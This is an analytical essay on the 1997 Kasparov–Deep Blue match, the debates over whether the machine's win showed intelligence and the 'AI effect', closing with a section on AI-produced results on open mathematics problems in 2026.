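|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Kasparov won | 1–0 |
| 2 | Black | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
| 3 | White | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | Black | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | White | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | Black | Deep Blue won | 2½–3½ |

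Kasparov won game 1 by waiting. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat soon after the match, says that none of his pieces crossed the fourth rank. Near the end, in a lost position, Deep Blue made a rook move that nobody could explain. It came from a bug, according to Slashdot's review of Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* reports that Campbell later attributed such a glitch to a safeguard that made the program play a random move when it could not select a best one.

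The move became famous because of how Kasparov supposedly interpreted it. In the version that the forecaster Nate Silver popularized, Kasparov took the bug as a sign that the machine had seen a checkmate 20 or more moves away, and never recovered. Hsu's book says that Kasparov's team spent the night on the move and reached a similar conclusion. But *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) summarizes Kasparov's own account, in which he dismissed the move as the sort of thing computers do when they are lost. What he wrote in *Time* that month supports his account. He called game 2 the decisive one and said it had left "a scar in my memory".

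In game 2 Kasparov chose a closed, passive opening because computers were thought to play such positions badly, but Deep Blue outplayed him. The obvious plan was to invade with the queen on b6 and win pawns, but this would have given Black some counterplay. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then put its bishop on e4, which left Kasparov with almost no counterplay. He could not believe that a machine had passed up the pawns.

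Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to any chess programmer. Deep Blue first rated the queen move highest, but its score dropped as the search went deeper. The program then spent about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance, looking for a better move. Bishop to e4 kept the gains without the concessions, and the search was deep enough to cover everything that mattered.

Kasparov resigned on move 45. Over lunch the next day, his team told him he could have drawn. The Independent published the line that week. It begins with Black's queen moving to e3. If White then takes the bishop on d6, Black plays the rook to e8 and either wins a bishop back or gives perpetual check. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the final position only "possibly drawn". Kasparov had not looked for the line because he assumed the computer would have prevented it, but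 the drawing sequence was slightly too long for Deep Blue's search.

Kasparov had chances in the three draws that followed. Analysts found at least one win he had missed in game 4, and in game 5 Deep Blue escaped from a bad endgame by ignoring his advancing pawn and setting up a perpetual check. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he looked beaten by then.

Game 6 lasted 19 moves and less than an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann, a defence he rarely played, and on his seventh move he pushed a pawn to h6 before developing his bishop to d6. Deep Blue answered by giving up a knight for the pawn on e6. Kasparov's king got stuck in the centre, and he never managed to develop his pieces.

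Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had mixed up the order of two moves, as did The Independent. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he played the pawn move deliberately, knowing that the knight sacrifice was strong but expecting the machine to retreat the knight. Slashdot's review also considers a gamble possible, because other programs of the time might well have lost that position as White. If it was a gamble, it failed because of human preparation. The knight sacrifice, the most famous move of the match, came from Deep Blue's opening book and not from its search. Broekhuyse (2017) relates in *Garry Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* that the team had changed that part of the book very late. Deep Blue still had to conduct the attack itself.

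### What six games can show

A margin of one point in six games is weak evidence of which player was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each will win a six-game match about 39% of the time, and they will tie about 23% of the time. Deep Blue's score would therefore be ordinary for a player equal to Kasparov and unsurprising for one somewhat weaker. Kasparov was still ahead 6½–5½ over both matches, although he had faced a different machine in each.

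The result does rule out a large gap in Kasparov's favour. A player rated 200 points below an opponent scores about 25% and, on similar assumptions about draws, would win a six-game match only about once in 70 attempts. These figures treat the games as independent, but the second game clearly affected how Kasparov played the later ones. A machine has the advantage of not being unsettled by earlier games, and it is fair to count that as part of its strength in a match.

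Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that Deep Blue was not yet better than the best human players. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. They also pointed out that IBM had paid for its match with the champion, while a human challenger had to qualify by beating other grandmasters. The point about qualifying is stronger, since converting chances is part of playing well. A positional player like Anatoly Karpov might have given the machine more trouble, but Deep Blue never played another match.

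Even on the morning of game 6, Campbell expected the match to end in a draw and thought a rematch was likely. He later told Scientific American that IBM stopped because it had achieved its goal and wanted to move on to other research.

### The accusation

After game 3, Kasparov publicly suggested that people might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves. He could not see how the same machine could find bishop to e4 and then miss an "easy" draw. He attributed one move to "the hand of God", and a week after the match he told the New York Times that without an explanation he had "to imagine human interference". Campbell was livid. C. J. Tan, who managed the project, said that Kasparov had prepared to play a computer, "But we programmed it to play like a grandmaster."

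Kasparov never produced evidence that anyone had interfered. The pattern that puzzled him arose because one idea was within reach of Deep Blue's search, while the other, a draw that Kasparov also missed, was just beyond it.

Kasparov's complaints about the match conditions were better founded. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he objected that IBM was player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor at once. Schaeffer and Plaat agreed but noted that this had not troubled him in 1996, when he won. During the match, IBM also refused his request for printouts of the machine's analysis of game 2. Benjamin defended the refusal by saying that nobody would expect a human opponent to explain his thinking halfway through. Hoekenga writes that Kasparov received the printouts the day after the match, but Kasparov said in *Time* that he still did not have the complete set. IBM later put the logs online. Kasparov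 demanded a ten-game rematch under an independent organizer, with all the money going to the winner and the logs of ten practice games provided in advance.

Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster on the Deep Blue team, said years later that IBM had posted a Russian-speaking guard at his request so that he could learn what Kasparov said to his assistant after the games. Broekhuyse repeats this in his review of Kasparov's book. Eavesdropping would be poor sportsmanship if the story is true, but it is a different charge from letting a person choose Deep Blue's moves, and it would not explain how the machine played game 2.

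### From mystery to alarm clock

Kasparov admired Deep Blue's play despite his suspicion. In the same essay in Time, he wrote that the machine's sense of danger in game 2 might deserve a Nobel Prize. Some years later he told a German newspaper that a computer giant had been allowed to "steal the result" (excerpted in ChessBase's *I have learnt a lot from Kramnik*). Yet in ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002), he called Deep Blue's play in some games "close to perfection". He was answering Vladimir Kramnik, who was about to play Fritz and had said it was stronger than Deep Blue, and Kasparov had an obvious reason to defend the opponent that had beaten him.

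By 2010 Kasparov no longer found Deep Blue mysterious. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that it was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", though he added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock did not make him feel any better. This in effect answered his own question from 1996 by saying that the same move, made for a machine's reasons, was not intelligent in any interesting sense.

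*Deep Thinking*, the book Kasparov wrote with Mig Greengard, appeared in 2017. Reviewing the games with modern engines had changed his mind about how well both sides had played. In a December 2016 podcast with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, he said that he now respected the Deep Blue team more but thought less of both his own play and the machine's. He said that an engine on a laptop would now beat Deep Blue easily. Deep Blue's play had seemed almost perfect in 2002, but it now looked like that of an ordinary strong program that made mistakes, and Kasparov seemed to have played below his best.

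Kasparov also withdrew his main charge, that Deep Blue had cheated. Schaeffer's *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (2017) quotes the book, in which he says his answer had always been "I don't know" but after twenty years was "no". According to a review in The Wall Street Journal (2017), he now also doubted that IBM had spied on his team's private discussions. But *Demis Hassabis reviews "Deep Thinking"* (2017) reports that Kasparov still thought IBM had violated the spirit of fair competition by hiding useful information. He was also still angry about the lack of a rematch, and called science "the real victim of this betrayal".

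### What Kasparov thought the win meant

In *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov argues that chess was never complex enough to reveal much about machine intelligence. From the 1970s on, programmers knew that faster hardware and better search would eventually produce a program that could beat the world champion, and only the date was uncertain. If Deep Blue had not beaten him, a less finely tuned machine would have beaten him or his successor within a few years. Kasparov found AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, much more interesting because it learned by playing against itself, and DeepMind's founder, Hassabis, agreed.

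The book is more hopeful about people and machines working together. In 1998, Kasparov had introduced "Advanced Chess", in which each player uses a computer. In a 2005 "freestyle" tournament (which Collins misdates to 1995), entrants could combine people and computers as they liked, and two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters with strong machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He told Mols, who interviewed him about the book in *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, that he was sure this held in every field where people and machines cooperate.

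That is a lot to conclude from one tournament, and even in chess the advantage did not last. Kasparov accepts in the book that engines will improve until a human partner adds nothing. Campbell made a similar point at their joint appearance in 2022, which IoT World Today reported. He described four phases: computers are at first too weak to help an expert, then useful but inferior, then very good with gaps that people can fill, and finally so good that people can hardly improve their play. He put chess in the last phase.

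Kasparov was less settled on whether machines can be creative. Hassabis reads the book as saying that chess engines calculate but cannot innovate. Yet when Mols asked him about this, Kasparov said that machines could be creative if judged by their results, and that "We shouldn't be too demanding about the process." By that standard, the pawn sacrifice of 1996 was creative, and the comparison with an alarm clock looks too harsh.

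Kasparov has not returned to his 1989 view. In remarks that Friedel (2026) excerpts in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, he counts chess among the tasks that are hard for people but relatively easy for machines, and says that recognizing a face or picking up an object proved far harder to automate.

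## Whether the win showed intelligence: the brute-force objection and the AI effect

People who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent gave different reasons. Some thought chess was the wrong kind of problem, and some thought a mind has to be conscious. Others objected that the machine searched blindly, or that it could do nothing except play chess. Kasparov compared it to an alarm clock, and others compared it to a pocket calculator, a flowerpot or a cash register. Several of the best-known remarks date from February 1996, when Deep Blue had won one game but lost the match, although people often quote them as reactions to its 1997 win.

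### Triviality and consciousness

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, gave two arguments in the 1996 New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review reprinted. He called chess "a trivial game" from a purely mathematical point of view because, unlike in football or war, the players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move. He therefore considered a machine that beats people at chess no more important than a calculator that beats them at arithmetic. He also held that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether Deep Blue worried about its next move or whether its wife was bored by the length of the games.

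The argument from triviality fails because a best move can exist without anyone being able to find it. Shannon had shown that checking every line would take far too long, so neither Deep Blue nor Kasparov could see the solution to chess. Searle was right that chess is a closed problem, in which the moves are fixed and nothing off the board matters. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher van Gelder (1997) used this to distinguish formal intelligence, which works in well-defined, self-contained domains, from common sense, which works where nobody can list the options or say in advance what will be relevant, as in conversation. He thought Deep Blue had a significant amount of formal intelligence and no common sense.

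The argument from consciousness is harder to answer, but it makes chess irrelevant. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, made it in Time while the 1997 match was still tied. People cannot do arithmetic without using their minds, he wrote, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that "arithmetic can be done without a mind." He argued that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot because it wanted nothing and feared nothing. He accepted that computers might one day be better than people at nearly everything, and even write fluent poetry, and still have nothing to say. On that view, no performance could be evidence of a mind, so the match could not show whether Deep Blue had one, whoever won.

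Herbert Simon told the Times that human thought consists of a great capacity for recognition and an ability to search selectively. Deep Blue had both to some degree, since it evaluated positions in a sophisticated way and discarded useless lines, and so, he said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." This is a low bar, because even plain alpha-beta pruning discards lines, and it does so by arithmetic, without judging which moves look promising. Simon seems not to have minded, because he thought any computer that searched selectively was thinking to some degree.

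Douglas Hofstadter drew the opposite conclusion from the same games. In 1979 he had expected that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Now he said, "I used to think chess required thought", but he had realized it didn't. In his view, Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

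### Blind search and narrowness

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, also compared Deep Blue with an airplane, but to make the opposite point. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Thinking corresponds to flapping, one of several ways to get into the air, in Hofstadter's comparison and to flying itself in McDermott's, so the two could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it thought.

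Some commentators said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched millions of lines "blindly" without understanding the position. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from smaller steps that are not intelligent, because an intelligent step would itself need explaining. A neuron carries out hundreds of tiny operations a second, and none of them is intelligent on its own.

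People also have poor access to their own methods. When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew, and they usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so. He agreed that grandmasters probably don't examine that many. But suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. We call it insight when the right one "just occurs" to him, but we would call the same process blind if a computer's log showed it checking all 10,000.

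This removes an objection to calling Deep Blue intelligent, but it does not establish that it was. Some processes made of unintelligent steps must be intelligent, but not all of them are. McDermott went further, saying that if an explicit algorithm gives essentially the same results as an intelligent process, its results are intelligent too. Ken Thompson's endgame table is a difficult case for that claim, because it plays perfectly by looking up the answers and few people would say that it thinks.

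McDermott's own reason for calling Deep Blue unintelligent was that it was so narrow. It could not recognize a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. Van Gelder traces this argument to Descartes, who proposed telling people from machines built to imitate them by testing whether they could converse and whether they could do many different things.

The strongest objection is that Deep Blue could only play chess, since anyone could check this without settling what consciousness is or looking inside the machine. Deep Blue therefore lacked general intelligence, but whether it had any intelligence at all depends on whether skill in a single domain counts. McDermott began by calling the machine unintelligent but ended by suggesting that it was "a little bit" intelligent, because it knew a tremendous amount about an incredibly narrow area.

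### IBM's denial

One dismissal came from IBM, whose FAQ on the website for the matches said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Richard Korf disputed this in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), presented at a workshop on the match. He granted that IBM seemed to mean the simulation of human intelligence, and that Deep Blue certainly did not play as people do, but he argued that AI had always been broader. Korf thought that if any technique deserved to be called AI, it was Deep Blue's main method, alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation function, which AI researchers had developed in the 1950s largely for problems like chess.

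IBM did give some credit to expert systems, a branch of AI that encodes specialists' knowledge as rules, and cited the opening book as an example. Korf pointed out that the book was a table of moves, not a set of rules, and that it covered only the start of the game. He suspected that "expert systems" simply sounded better to the public than "artificial intelligence", a name tainted by years of failed promises, including a chess champion within ten years. Van Gelder suggested another motive, that IBM did not want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein.

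Korf worried more about the effect on the field. Computer vision, robotics, machine learning and other areas had begun as parts of AI, but many of their researchers no longer considered themselves to be working in AI. If each branch leaves once it succeeds, AI is left with only its failures and work too new to have proved itself. He wanted the field to reclaim computer chess. IBM has since moved partly towards his view. *Deep Blue*, a page on IBM's current website, still credits "brute force computing power" but also presents the win as heralding a future of artificial intelligence.

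### Tesler's Theorem

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that whenever somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking.

The best-known statement of the idea appears in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where Hofstadter writes that once programmers have captured some mental function, people soon stop regarding it as essential to real thinking. He credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler and gives "Tesler's Theorem" as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler writes in *CV*, an online list of his adages, that his actual words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

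Hofstadter's version fits Korf's complaint that the research field loses its successes, which could happen even if nobody changed their mind about intelligence. Tesler's version is about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so have to say that whatever a machine does is something else. Tesler added that they do the same with animals. Hofstadter published his description of the AI effect 17 years before he decided that chess did not require thought.

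### Experiments on the AI effect

A handful of quotations cannot show how common this reaction is. The psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) tested something close to it in *The AI Effect*, using five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted 20 human attributes into "shared" ones, such as using logic or language, which people thought AI was capable of, and "distinctive" ones, such as personality, morality and relationships, which people saw as belonging to humans. Participants rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for shared attributes and large for distinctive ones.

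According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the main experiment divided about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. The group that read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the group that read about trees did.

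This is good evidence that news about AI shifts what people value in themselves, and random assignment makes it likely that the article caused the shift. It is less direct evidence about Deep Blue because the participants judged what is essential to being human rather than what counts as intelligence, and they did not judge a task before and after a machine mastered it. Some may also have taken "essential" to mean "what sets humans apart", in which case learning that machines use language is a good reason to rate personality higher.

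Later experiments on a related question found that the opposite reaction is also possible. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, people attributed a humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional abilities, and this led them to see actual people as less human. When a machine had abilities that no person could have, they contrasted it with people instead. Searching 200 million positions a second is such an ability, so Deep Blue may have been especially easy to set apart from people.

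### When a lower estimate is fair

Learning that a task is easier than it looked is a good reason to think less of it as a test, though people who raise the AI effect often imply that critics who did so were cheating.

Suppose someone in 1990 thinks a machine with general intelligence would have a 90% chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow search program would have a 2% chance. If a machine of unknown design then wins, the win favours general intelligence over narrow search by 0.90 / 0.02, or 45 to 1. If this person had initially thought there was a 10% chance that the machine was generally intelligent (odds of 1 to 9), the win would raise that probability to about 83% (odds of 45 to 9).

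Now the builders explain that the machine does only narrow search, and others confirm that this is enough to win. For the next machine of unknown design, the 2% should rise to about 90%. The ratio then falls to about 1, so a win leaves the person's belief at 10%. The 2% was a mistake about chess, and correcting it does not shift the standard.

A ratio of 1 also means that winning is no evidence *against* general intelligence. The lower estimate justifies saying that chess cannot settle whether a machine is intelligent, but not that a machine that plays well must be stupid. The estimate also does not apply to people, who cannot search as Deep Blue did. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team told Scientific American that it made sense to measure AI by chess because the game calls for strategy, foresight and logic. People do need these abilities to play chess well, so Hofstadter could stop using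 chess as a test for machines and still admire Kasparov's mind.

The excuse gets weaker each time someone uses it. Suppose a person gives narrow methods a 2% chance of succeeding at each of three tasks, and they succeed at all three. If the tasks were independent, the chance of that was 1 in 125,000. The person should conclude that these estimates were far too low and start with a higher one for a fourth task. Or the methods may be less narrow than the person supposed.

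The example also depends on the assumption that search and intelligence are rival explanations of a win. Simon would have rejected that assumption, because he thought selective search was a large part of intelligence. Data on how often narrow programs win would not settle his disagreement with Searle.

### Who had named a standard in advance

A lower estimate is more convincing from someone who said beforehand what would count. Several of the people who disagreed most about Deep Blue were equally consistent by that measure. Searle had argued against mechanical thought in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, years before either match, and Gelernter published his argument before he knew who would win. On the other side, Simon had said in the 1950s that a machine could think in the ordinary sense of the word. Korf wrote in the body of his paper, before the rematch, that a win should be hailed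 as "a glorious success for AI". John McCarthy complained that computer chess had turned into a sport in 1989, when no program could yet beat the champion.

McDermott's case is less clear. He admitted that he had told his students in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best players, and his essay raising the narrowness objection came after the win. But the objection was already old, so he did not invent it to explain away the result.

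Hofstadter named a standard in advance, then dropped it once a machine came close to meeting it. So did Kasparov, who in 1989 had thought that a machine able to beat the champion could also write the best plays. Shannon had foreseen in 1950 that people might respond to a good chess program by narrowing their idea of thinking. In the 1996 Times story, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. To his credit, Hofstadter admitted his mistake openly and committed himself to a new standard, music and literature, which he said deal with mortality, resignation and joy, and require a soul. He would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer ever produced either at an artistic level.

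### Hofstadter's change of mind in 2023

By 2023 Hofstadter did feel that way. In Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. Then goals he had considered unreachable "started toppling": beating Kasparov at chess, which Deep Blue did, followed by Go, translation, sensible answers to difficult questions and even poetry. He found it traumatic to watch his core beliefs collapse, and thought machines might soon eclipse humanity, perhaps in five years, perhaps in twenty.

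He also argued for taking the new systems seriously, based on an account of meaning from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences. He thought its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. He was willing to say that a system's symbols have meaning when they correspond consistently to real things over a long time. He believed that systems like ChatGPT now met this condition much of the time, despite some absurd mistakes. He reasoned that if there is meaning, there are ideas, and that ideas imply thinking, which brings some degree of consciousness.

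Hofstadter called this a slippery slope, and its last step is the weakest. Searle and Gelernter would have rejected it, since both denied that a system's performance could show that it was conscious. But Hofstadter was applying a standard he had published more than forty years earlier, and he took no pleasure in the result. In 1996 he had said that Deep Blue's win in the first game had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent, but he now counted its defeat of Kasparov among the first signs of what was coming.

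### Counterexamples in mathematics in 2026

A dispute much like the one over brute force arose in 2026, when AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observed in August that almost all the most famous of these results, including those on the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture, were counterexamples, meaning objects that break a supposed general rule. He added that language models could also find difficult proofs, and that he expected his remarks to become outdated quickly.

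Gowers also warned that "counterexample" is hard to define. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some threshold is the sum of three primes. Logically, his threshold is a counterexample to the claim that no threshold works, but mathematicians call the result a theorem.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published the same month, used the pattern to argue that AI still had serious limits. It divided AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. (The categories overlap, since its example of a new application, the unit distance result, is also a counterexample.) For the Jacobian conjecture, the essay said, the hard part was finding the right object among many possibilities, and checking it was quick. If most of AI's successes were like that, a narrow skill at searching could explain them, which is how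 critics had explained Deep Blue's.

In early October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%, so most of the results were not counterexamples. The figure does not show whether AI finds counterexamples more often than human mathematicians do. AI's most famous result by late November was also a proof. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

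Gowers had described the famous cases accurately and with proper cautions, but the pattern did not last. The Schneier on Security essay set a second standard, saying that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, and that this distinction might not last long either. Counting counterexamples cannot test this standard, and one of OpenAI's October papers shows how hard it is to apply. The paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that had seemed out of reach. According to Leech and colleagues, it also introduced a new sieve (a tool for isolating numbers such as primes), but the paper described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.
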